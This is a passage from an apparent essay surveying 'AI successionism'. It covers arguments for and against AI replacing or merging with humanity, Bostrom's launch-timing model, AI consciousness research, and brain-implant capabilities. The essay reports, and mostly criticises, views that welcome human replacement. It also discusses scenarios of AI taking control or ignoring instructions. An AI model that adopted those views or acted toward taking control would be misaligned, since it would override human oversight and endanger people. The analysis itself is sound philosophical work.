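But the two views are not clearly distinct. Moravec wrote in 1993 that, "depending on your point of view", the robots he described would be a worthy successor to humanity, or humanity would have "transformed itself into something quite new". He repeated the line two years later in a talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. Sutton's conclusion also covers both outcomes. Anyone outside the biologist's select group would find it hard to tell a merger from replacement.

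So the distinction matters most to people who expect to be transformed. They would survive if uploading and merging work as they hope, while everyone else would have to rely on the posthumans' goodwill.

Torres goes further and counts many of those who want transformation as "pro-extinctionists". Torres accepts that someone could want posthumans and ordinary humans to coexist, but considers this "coexistence view" totally implausible, arguing that people would be useless to posthumans and would take up resources. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, who signed up with a company to have his brain digitised after his death, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei has written that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" and that they carry risks.

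This part of the objection is weaker. If Torres is right that coexistence would fail, Amodei has made a terrible mistake about what his hopes lead to, but that doesn't mean he favours extinction, any more than an engineer who wrongly thinks a bridge is safe favours its collapse. Torres says that Amodei would probably never state publicly that our species should die out, but that may be because he doesn't think it should.

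The word is still useful for describing people who want AI to replace humanity, but it is misleading if readers assume that everyone who rejects the label wants to keep humans as they are.

### Inevitability and consent

Sutton does not treat the inevitability of succession as a reason to approve of it, though critics often accuse successionists of this mistake. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and argued separately for welcoming it. But the prediction helps his case a lot, because people are easier to persuade to see the good in something when they think they can't prevent it.

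The claim that superintelligence is inevitable can also help to make itself true. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) criticises technology leaders who present it as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes meeting someone who was building superintelligence at a major AI laboratory. He thought that rule by a benevolent AI was not his "preferred outcome" but that nobody could now stop superintelligence. He could fairly answer that his employer would replace him within a month if he left. But each of his colleagues could say the same, and if they all acted on the belief that superintelligence can be stopped, the claim that nobody can stop it would no longer be true.

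Consent is a more serious problem for Sutton, because he raised it himself. He told Patel that it is very important for change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Yet his argument that succession is unstoppable starts from the claim that people have no consensus about how the world should be run. That disagreement also guarantees that many people will not have agreed to succession.

He could reply that no great change has ever had everyone's consent. Nobody voted for agriculture, and, as he pointed out, children keep adopting values that seem strange to their grandparents. This is true, but hunter-gatherers, who did not consent to agriculture, lost most of their land to farmers.

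A truly voluntary succession would probably be incomplete. Some people would merge with machines and others might choose not to have children, but groups such as the Amish would presumably stay human and keep having large families. Unless somebody forced them to stop, there would still be humans. If Sutton means what he says about consent, he should want a future in which AI flourishes and people can remain human if they want to, which is much less alarming than most of what he says about succession.

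### Flattering stories

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers a psychological explanation for successionism. People who build AI may also believe that it could be catastrophic, which conflicts with their wish to be on the right side of history and to expect a good future. Most of them relieve this tension with familiar justifications, such as that it is better for the good guys to get there first, or that the risk isn't so high. Kulveit considers successionism a less common but unsurprising way to relieve it. People who believe that humanity was never worth much and that its replacement will be magnificent don't need to feel bad about building that replacement.

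This probably explains some of the cheerfulness on the hotel balcony. It explains Moravec less well, since he was making these claims in 1987, when robots could barely cross a room and he had little to feel guilty about. A belief can also be both comforting and true. Someone could just as easily say that people resist successionism because they like to think they are the most important things in the universe, or that safety researchers enjoy thinking they are saving the world.

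Some successionists already explain their opponents this way. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, has the impression that these successionists think ordinary people have caught "a reprehensible mind virus" that makes them favour humans over AI. In the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, one reader worried that Kulveit was escalating "memetic warfare" between the safety and accelerationist camps, and another replied that survival requires good ammunition. Neither side's diagnosis helps decide whether a future without humans would be worse, but Kulveit's is a good reason to give little weight to the mere fact that some AI researchers feel fine about it.

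### How many people hold the view

No one seems to have surveyed a representative sample of AI researchers, or of the public, on whether AI should replace humanity. The available evidence consists of a few personal impressions and some surveys on related subjects.

Accounts of how common successionism is conflict, and none of the three here gives a count. Vox says that it "is not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential, based on one symposium and some well-known names. Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that believers are few but hold positions of great influence. Panickssery thinks "a large fraction" of the AI safety and alignment community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI. All three could be right if a few dozen successionists hold influential positions and many more people would agree to replacement only under conditions that may never hold.

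The only percentage in circulation is for support of handover, in which humans stay alive. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, with even more support inside the AI companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she wrote the essay, so she was still getting to know the community. Her estimate also doesn't directly measure support for replacement. The man she met at the laboratory preferred handover because he was afraid that everyone might die.

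Surveys give some idea of how the public would react to the prospect of an AI successor. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) draws on nationally representative samples of American adults from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and a worthy successor would have to be both. Moral concern for AI and the sense that it is a threat both rose between 2021 and 2023, so people can apparently care about how AI is treated and still not want it to exist.

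*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the nearest thing to a count of successionists among researchers, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 25 percent chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30 percent. These figures don't show how many researchers are successionists, since a researcher could expect conscious AI and be horrified at the thought of giving it the planet. They suggest that AI researchers as a group are no more likely than the public to expect conscious AI soon.

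## What ought to survive: living people, the species or minds of any kind

Successionists think it is prejudiced to expect conscious machines and still refuse to let them have the planet. The usual word for this is "speciesism", which the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 and the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in his writing about animals. Singer argued that a pain matters equally whoever feels it. He saw ignoring a pig's pain because the animal is a pig as the same sort of mistake as ignoring a person's pain because of their race. If he is right about pigs, the same principle should apply to any machine that can feel.

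### The argument for stepping aside

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Derek Shiller uses this idea to argue for human extinction. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including the capacity to fall in love and appreciate mathematics. He also assumes that the builders could leave out ageing, cruelty and desires nobody can satisfy.

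Shiller then considers what people owe to the future. Most would agree that it is wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. But a different climate policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the victims of a ruined climate would never have existed under a better policy. The harmful policy must therefore be wrong because it brings about a worse future when a better one was available, not because it makes those people worse off. If so, Shiller sees no good reason to stop at avoiding harm, and thinks people should also make the future much better when they can do so with little sacrifice. Since artificial creatures would get better lives out of the same land, energy and materials, Shiller concludes that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race".

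His proposal is milder than that sentence makes it sound. Nobody would die early or against their will. Each generation would be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He would not bar anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only "the good and decent thing". He would even accept keeping a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, in which case the species would not go extinct.

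To people who think flaws give human life its depth, Shiller replies that designers could build in whatever flaws improve a life, including gambling problems. He adds that it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had already given us exactly the right ones. He tells those who would rather improve humans that starting afresh is easier than repairing a body that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

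His case therefore depends on scarcity, as Faggella's did. Shiller also relies on the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who thinks that parents choosing among the children they could have should pick the one likely to have the best life. But that principle is about which child to have, and it doesn't imply that a couple should remain childless so that a luckier couple can have more. Shiller extends the principle this far by counting AIs as our children, and people who don't already think of them that way have no reason to accept that step.

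### Taking humanity's side

Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* includes a useful test of the speciesism charge. Suppose scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and we could stop it with a computer virus. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who called Elon Musk a "specieist", would side with the humans. Alexander adds that it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

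Alexander appeals to people's rights to life, liberty and property. People have a right not to be killed even if they aren't superior to their attacker or especially fond of their own kind. This fully rebuts anyone who would let a successor take over by force, but it doesn't rebut Shiller, whose successors don't attack anyone. Anyone who objects to his plan has to defend wanting humans to continue even when their disappearance would violate nobody's rights.

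Bernard Williams, a philosopher who thought the charge of speciesism misguided, imagined aliens who were wiser and more benevolent than humans and who concluded that the world would be better without us. He thought the only question left for a human tempted to agree with them was whose side they were on. Such loyalty is common and mostly respectable. Parents feed their own children before other people's, and a small nation can want its language to survive without thinking it superior. But loyalty has limits. A mother may spend her wages on her daughter but may not take another child's kidney for her. By the same reasoning, humans may use what they have to keep humanity going, but may not mistreat conscious machines or claim every planet in the galaxy.

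Robin Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, meaning that they treat its being different as a reason to hate and control it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this accusation more seriously than most people in AI safety do in his ten-essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). In the fourth essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, he replies that some differences are worth fearing. If Bob differs from you in that he likes murder, you aren't a bigot for fearing him. Everyone also draws moral lines somewhere, or they could not eat apples or own laptops. Carlsmith points out that the best-known AI pessimists, including Yudkowsky, care about the welfare of happy, sentient machines, whatever they are made of.

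Hanson has a better point about future humans. Values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, mostly, he thinks, through competition and accident, and our descendants' values may be as strange to us as any AI's. He argues that since we are glad the Greeks did not fix the future to suit themselves, we should not fix it to suit ourselves. Carlsmith answers that this gladness is poor evidence, because almost any being is glad of the process that produced it, and even creatures who loved causing suffering would be. He would ask instead whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood us fully. Aristotle might, if someone could persuade him that slavery was wrong. But if nothing could have reconciled him to our values, he had a reason to resist them, even though we are glad he failed.

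Carlsmith admits that this leads to an uncomfortable conclusion. If human values will drift until the future is worthless by our standards, then caring about the future means controlling our descendants more. He looks for an alternative in the ways people already live with those who disagree with them, such as tolerance and respect for boundaries, but doesn't think these are enough to guarantee a good future.

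### People who exist and beings who might

Humans also differ from Shiller's creatures in that they already exist. A person who dies loses something, but if nobody ever builds a blissful machine, no machine misses out. Many philosophers conclude that living people have claims on us that merely possible beings do not, and on that view the happiness of future machines could never justify killing anyone alive today.

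This reply weakens once conscious AIs exist, because they are then no longer merely possible, and switching them off would deprive them of something too. It protects people best before anyone builds the successor, which is also when they can most easily decide not to build it. Like the argument from rights, it does little against a gradual replacement in which every living person has a full life.

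Living people who want humanity to continue after them would lose something if machines gradually replaced it. Much of what they do, from planting oaks to researching cancer, would make less sense if nobody came afterwards. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, accepts this but argues that artificial offspring could provide a "collective afterlife", his term for human-like lives that continue after our own. His argument is more plausible for mathematicians and composers, whose work could interest a mind of any kind, than for cancer researchers, whose work would be useful to the machines only if they got cancer.

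The writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel would not accept a substitute for humanity. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, he treats keeping humanity human as a moral axiom, which won't persuade someone who starts from a different one. But he also argues that the less human a civilisation becomes, the harder it is for us to judge whether it is good. That is a reason for caution even if humans aren't special, because we know humanity's worth and could only guess at that of its replacement.

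Shiller finds it hard to see what is valuable in humans that couldn't also exist in a replacement. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought, more generally, that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even when they could swap it for something somewhat better. Someone who loves an old building, for example, doesn't want it demolished for a finer one. If Cohen is right, people can have reason to prefer humanity to a better successor without believing that humans are superior. That reason has limits, since people sometimes pull down a building that is making its occupants ill, but it is enough to resist replacement by something only a little better.

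### When a future without humans would be worth something

Matthew Barnett is a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he argues that AI differs from other threats to humanity because an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave the universe without any complex life. He thinks many people picture unaligned AI too crudely, as a machine that turns the galaxy into paperclips.

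Barnett says that even an AI that makes paperclips could be conscious and take satisfaction in them. He does not find a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch any more worthy than such an AI's desire for paperclips. He also doubts that real AIs will want anything so odd, because developers train them largely on human writing, so they should absorb many human ideas about what is valuable.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, is less hopeful. He thinks people are too quick to compare AI with children when companies are an equally good comparison. An AI that resembled a company might spread through the universe as an "automated PepsiCo", maximising some equivalent of profit. Christiano cares more about what a successor wants than about what it feels, because a being that wants good things will keep producing them. If a machine's goals only happen to involve some happy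 minds, nobody is trying to make those minds numerous or their lives good.

Factory farming supports Christiano's point, since being conscious has not made the animals' lives good. One reader of Barnett's essay similarly argued that AIs would probably spend far more time producing than consuming, so their experience at work would matter most. If fear or stress made them work better, an AI economy might contain a great deal of both. A future without humans could therefore be terrible as well as good if its AIs were conscious, and it would be worse than an empty universe if it were filled with suffering machines.

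A separate question is how closely a successor's values would have to resemble ours. In a 2024 lecture at Stanford, Carlsmith explained the worry, known as the fragility of value, that a small error in an AI's values could matter enormously once it had enough power. A libertarian and a utilitarian can agree on many policies because their options are limited, but if each could rearrange every atom in the universe, they would probably choose very different universes. Carlsmith did not present the argument as airtight. He also noted that it applies to people, and that on this reasoning you should worry about your own mother if she became a superintelligence.

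Barnett draws nearly the opposite lesson from human imperfection. Few humans want to fill the universe with happy beings. They mostly want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, they prefer to leave nature alone even when wild animals suffer, and they are having fewer children. So he thinks humans with aligned AI would not use the universe especially well, and unaligned AIs might do better. This is a fair criticism of humanity by utilitarian standards, but it matters less to anyone who thinks loving one's family is part of what makes a future worth having.

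Christiano would call an AI a good successor if he preferred giving it control of the world to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. In 2018 he guessed that choosing the right kind of unaligned AI might recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing at alignment, but said that more thought could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 percent.

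### What is known about AI consciousness in 2026

Nobody has shown whether any AI system is conscious. Today's models can describe inner states fluently, but they learned to write from people, who often describe their own, so a model with no experiences would probably do the same. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's denial that it is conscious is no better evidence than a claim that it is.

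Theories of consciousness disagree about whether software could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of information when it makes that information available to many of its processes at once, which software could do. Barnett relies on theories of this kind. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, and implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost none, whatever program it runs. In 2025 a team that included supporters of both theories published brain recordings from 256 people, which contradicted important predictions of each theory.

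Barnett also uses octopuses to argue that AI could be conscious. Many people think octopuses are conscious, but our last common ancestor with them was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved twice, it may arise fairly easily in complex minds. But octopuses and humans both have neurons, and both evolved in bodies that had to find food and avoid injury. A language model has neither neurons nor a body, so the octopus case makes AI consciousness a little more likely but doesn't show that present systems are conscious.

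Carlsmith notes that people now treat AIs as tools, which would matter a great deal if some AIs can be wronged, because companies are on course to run so many. People could later correct the mistake of treating such AIs as tools, but mistakenly giving the universe to machines that feel nothing would be permanent, since nobody would be left to notice. Even someone who would welcome conscious successors therefore has a reason to wait until the science improves.

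A reader put a similar argument to Barnett, saying that if humans keep control, they can still decide later to let AIs spread through the universe. Barnett replied that this unfairly favours human values, and that delay is not neutral because the people alive now will die and be replaced by other humans. He is right that delay has a downside, but the reader's argument depends only on a reasonable chance that future humans would choose well, not on humans being special.

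### Why living people might want to hurry

Barnett's case for speed starts from the people now alive. He thinks extinction by AI would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time. He adds that this would not be far worse than what will happen anyway, since without radical life extension those people will all die over the next several decades.

Barnett compares dying today and dying at the usual age with the very long lives AI might make possible. By that measure the two losses are close, even though for most people several decades is the difference between a life and no life. Someone who could have lived for 1,400 years, and expects 40 more without AI, loses 97 percent of that future by dying at the usual age and 100 percent by dying today.

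The 1,400-year figure comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which gives this reasoning in full. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, mortality, where other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, so that people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were between launching it now and never, living people would gain years on average as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

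Few people would act on the 97 percent figure, and Bostrom gives one reason why. Most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, because the years they already expect are worth more to them than the extra ones. In any case, never is not the only alternative to now. Safety research can lower the risk while people wait, so he goes on to work out how long they should wait. In his simplest model, the best time to launch is when the risk of everyone dying has fallen to

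(m − n) / (m + r)

where m is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, n is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Bostrom sets m at 2.5 percent, because a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year gives an average of 40 more years. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives about 19 percent. Starting from a 20 percent risk, people should wait eight months and then launch. Starting from 50 percent, they should wait a little over nine years.

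The 2.5 percent death rate strongly affects these results. It gives the right average lifespan, but it is more than three times the present death rate, because the world's population is fairly young and most deaths are still decades away. In the model, 22 percent of the people now alive would die during a ten-year wait, compared with about 7 percent at the present rate. Putting the present rate into the same formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19 percent to about 6 percent and lengthens the wait from eight months to nearly twelve years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it would still last years.

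In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the numbers. The correction doesn't change his broader conclusion that waiting for centuries makes no sense if only living people count. When he varies the assumptions, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the optimal wait, while expecting life after superintelligence to be much better shortens it. If researchers found a treatment for ageing without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer.

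Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until developers had a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. His reason is that researchers learn most about safety when they can study the actual system. The pause would help only if the people in charge were willing to act on bad test results. He also lists risks of pausing, such as pushing the work into military programmes or the pause becoming permanent, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

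The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, and he finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is the sort of existing person the paper is about, and he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

### What a year of delay costs

The simpler calculation applied to Buterin's four-year delay uses only the number of deaths. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73 percent. If every living person counts equally, and superintelligence would either end those deaths or kill everyone, a year's delay saves more living people than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points.

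That figure depends on its assumptions. It would halve if superintelligence could prevent only half of all deaths. It would also roughly halve if the risk were already 50 percent, because an early launch would then have an even chance of killing the people it was meant to save. Even if the cures took ten years to develop, delaying the launch by a year would still postpone them by one year and lead to about one year's deaths.

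Living people would also disagree among themselves. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in the next year, so they would benefit from a year's delay that cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. An 85-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 9 percent chance and would need a cut about a hundred times as large. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. He concedes that concern for each other may lead grandparents to prefer waiting and grandchildren to prefer hurrying.

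Selfishness could make the people in charge of AI reckless. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent from deploying AGI could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that a higher one should be acceptable to people who care mainly about their own survival, who might include an ageing head of state.

Barnett thinks delay is probably bad for living people unless the risk of extinction or something similar is above about one in three. The figure comes from the economist Chad Jones, who found that AI's economic benefits could justify a risk that high under one common assumption about how the value of extra wealth declines as people get richer. If the value declines faster, even infinite wealth justifies very little risk. If AI also lengthens lives, it can justify more risk, because years of life gained directly offset years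 lost.

Barnett tries to make such risks seem less outlandish by pointing out that most people accept a lifetime risk of more than 1 percent of dying in a car. But drivers choose to drive, and a car crash doesn't threaten all of humanity. A one-in-three limit is also the wrong guide to whether to wait, because even if launching today were better than never launching, waiting a year would be better still if it cut the risk by two percentage points.

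### Counting everyone who might live

Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and counting them changes the calculation. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for a million years, a fairly typical lifespan for a mammal species, 130 trillion more people would be born. If each of them counts as much as someone alive today, and a year's delay would not reduce their number, the delay would be worth its 60 million deaths if it cut the risk of extinction by about one in two million.

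Someone who cares about the species for its own sake could reach a similar conclusion without adding up lives. In Barnett's example, delaying a cure for ageing by a hundred years lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The delay would save an average of 82 million living people from extinction, but about 8 billion, nearly everyone now alive, would die waiting for the cure. People who count only the living would find this monstrous, while those who put the survival of the species first would readily accept it.

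Barnett rejects the second view as speciesist, and suspects it is the only one that clearly supports a long delay. Total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible regardless of who has it, usually support delay for the sake of trillions of future people. He thinks this is a mistake in the case of AI, because a civilisation of AIs might contain just as much well-being. If so, that well-being could exist even if humans went extinct, and most of the reason for delay would disappear.

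Uncertainty about whether AIs would be conscious is not enough to support that argument. Suppose a future run by unaligned AIs would be, on average, 10 percent less valuable than a human one. Extinction would then be as bad as losing 13 trillion lives, and a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about one in 200,000. Barnett's argument works only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value. He argues that AIs could turn out better than humans as well as worse, but nobody can estimate the balance that precisely. And if the AI future were 10 percent better, a total utilitarian would have a reason to hasten humanity's replacement, which few people who want faster AI would accept.

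Most people don't hold any of these views in pure form. A reply under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accepts that people also want the world not to end, and suggests treating concern for living people as one part of a fuller ethics. Someone with mixed views might accept delaying superintelligence by a few years for a modest gain in safety but refuse to delay it by a century, without having an exact rate for trading their parents' lives for their great-grandchildren's.

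## Whether merging with AI would preserve humans

Merging with AI seems to let people avoid choosing between their own lives and a better future without them, because the people now alive would become humanity's successors. The idea has supporters in several camps, partly because "merging" can mean anything from owning a smartphone to leaving one's body. Some of these supporters would strongly object to one another's reasons.

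### What people mean by merging

Sam Altman used "merge" very broadly in his 2017 essay "The Merge" (reprinted in full in The WinePress' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Predicts Man And Machine Will 'Merge'*, 2025). He thought the merge had begun a few years earlier, because phones told people what to do and social media feeds determined how they felt. He wrote that it might later involve electrodes in the brain, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot".

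This kind of everyday reliance doesn't physically alter people's brains or bodies, so both living people and the species survive it. But it may weaken their control. Altman admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms steered him toward. If that reliance was already a merger, people can lose control when they merge with machines.

A brain–computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it. People who have one are still human, and their children are born without it. The device could give its users more control over machines, but it could also give the company that runs its software some control over the users, especially if the device can change what they feel as well as record what they intend.

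Gradual replacement would go much further. Surgeons would replace brain tissue a little at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, until no living tissue was left. Cochlear implants already take over from damaged cells in the inner ear, but nobody can do this for the parts of the brain that think. Uploading would need a scan of the whole brain detailed enough to copy the mind, which is also a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

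Replacement and uploading could both carry human values and culture forward very well, since the new minds would start with a lifetime of human memories. But if everyone took one of these routes and nobody had children, *Homo sapiens* would die out. Substrate independence would have to be true for any minds to survive, and a living person would survive only if the resulting being was still that person. An upload might also have less control over its own life than a prisoner, because whoever owned the computer could pause it, edit it or run a thousand copies of it.

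### Why opposed camps want it

Altman wrote that humans and AI will fight if both want to be the dominant species, so "we should all want one team" whose members care about one another. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative he offered, humanity would be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away.

Joining two things doesn't give them the same interests, though, as Altman's trouble with his phone shows. A merger could also start a rivalry between people who had merged and people who hadn't. Torres doubts that the merged people would keep the others around for long.

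In May 2026 Altman posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this with his 2017 essay, in which humanity does not keep its current form. He could consistently hold both views, since merging with AI would be an extreme form of augmentation.

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, in 2016. That year he said that even a benevolent superintelligence might leave people in the position of house cats, and he suggested a direct link to the brain as the remedy. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes the company's vision as symbiosis with AI through a faster connection between people and machines. On this view, people think faster than they can type, so a direct connection could let them keep up with AI.

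The inventor and Google researcher Ray Kurzweil sees merging with AI as the next step in what people have always done. When he became an adviser to the brain-interface company Subsense in September 2026, he said the whole point of humans was to "expand who we are", Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. If expanding is what makes people human, merging with AI could hardly make them less human. But that definition would also count a being as human if it had expanded until it had no other human traits.

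Buterin wants humans to merge with AI so that they keep control. FXStreet (2023) reported his hope that brain interfaces would shorten the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, leaving people with "meaningful agency" over the world. He considers this safer than letting AI work alone because humans would take part in each decision. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly presents merging people with machines as one of the breakthroughs humans may need to keep their grasp on the world.

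The e/acc founders give a quite different reason in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They think only machine minds could reach the stars. Giulio Prisco, a writer who has belonged to the techno-optimist "extropian" movement since the 1990s, agrees with them in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023). However, he wants humans to settle the solar system first to keep the spirit alive. In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, McConaghy proposes "bci/acc", which would speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces so that humans could become superintelligent and help reshape the cosmos.

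Buterin and Verdon could therefore invest in the same laboratory. They would disagree once the biological part of the merged system started to slow down the rest. Buterin would want to keep that part because it was human, but the e/acc notes contain no reason to keep it.

### What brain implants can do in 2026

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. He can now move a cursor by thinking about it, and in *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine, Vance calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg".

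More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by November 2026, when American regulators allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can lead to approval. The implant turns the movements people intend into commands for a computer. It does not cure paralysis or restore natural speech, as Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

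According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), several Neuralink users have moved a cursor at more than 10 bits per second, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.) Others type 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and the company is aiming for 140. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another typing implant that reaches about 22 words a minute.

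The most thorough evidence of what an implant can do in daily life comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), a study of a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Software connected to 256 electrodes in his brain turns his attempts to speak into text. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. The software got 53 percent of his sentences exactly right at the first attempt. In tests where he voiced sentences from a screen, it got more than 99 percent of words right, but he spoke at only 31 words a minute.

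By comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts typing on a phone at 36 words a minute and conversation at 160. The fastest speech implant in that review reached 78, with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Any of these devices may be worth brain surgery for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person would communicate more slowly with one than by talking.

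Musk predicts that Neuralink's data rates will pass the record "by orders of magnitude", according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Jiang doubts that people could use such rates, citing a survey of human performance by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister. In nearly all the tasks they surveyed, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, people make choices at about 10 bits per second. Someone typing 120 words a minute, for example, produces ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. By the same conversion, the man with ALS manages about 5 bits per second and ordinary conversation runs at about 13.

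If deciding what to say is the slow part, more electrodes will make an implant more accurate but won't make its owner think faster. Neuralink's rival Paradromics advertises a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second, but that measures what its device can pick up. A microphone also records far more than 10 bits per second from someone who is saying very little. People don't seem short of incoming information either, since *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* estimates that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much as people act on.

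Jiang concedes that the brain may contain a faster stream of plans and meanings that never gets out through the mouth or hands, but nobody has measured one. Musk's case for Neuralink works only if this stream exists and is enormous, because language models already write thousands of words a minute.

### AI could arrive first

Even a very good interface would be little help if it came after superintelligence. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). By that timeline, people would live alongside AI at least as capable as they are for about 16 years before they could merge with it, which would give AI plenty of time to take control if it were going to.

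The companies trying to merge humans with AI do not expect to do it quickly. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says he co-founded it in a personal capacity, though OpenAI is also an investor. Merge Labs plans to read the brain with ultrasound, which can reach several centimetres into it, while today's most ambitious electrodes reach a few millimetres. Neurons would need added proteins to make their activity show up clearly, presumably delivered by gene therapy. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* points out that no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, another founder, told Core Memory that the work "will probably take many years".

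Subsense wants people to inhale tiny particles that would travel to the brain and respond to magnetic coils in a cap. So far it has experimented on mice and shown visitors a cap that doesn't work.

Naomi Bashkansky is more optimistic about the timing. She left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a company that trains AI to turn brain signals into text without surgery. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), she predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to their AIs by thinking. She may be right that a headband could reach the public sooner than an implant. But the headband would be a more convenient way to give instructions, and an AI that had stopped following instructions could ignore those too.

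AI might also solve the problem itself. OpenAI expects it to speed up Merge Labs' research, and a superintelligence could perhaps design in a month what would take neuroscientists fifty years. People would then have to let it rewire their brains. If they could safely trust it to do that, they would already have solved alignment, so merging could not be how they made AI safe. Anyone who wants to merge before superintelligence arrives has to slow AI down, which is one of the uses Buterin sees for his proposed pause.

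### Whether the human part would last

Even if the interface arrives in time, the merged system would still have to compete with AI that had no human attached. Suppose a job needs 100 hours of human work, and AI can do 99 of those hours a thousand times faster. The AI's share shrinks to six minutes, but the remaining hour of human judgement still takes an hour. A company that gave that hour to the AI as well would finish the job in six minutes instead of 66.

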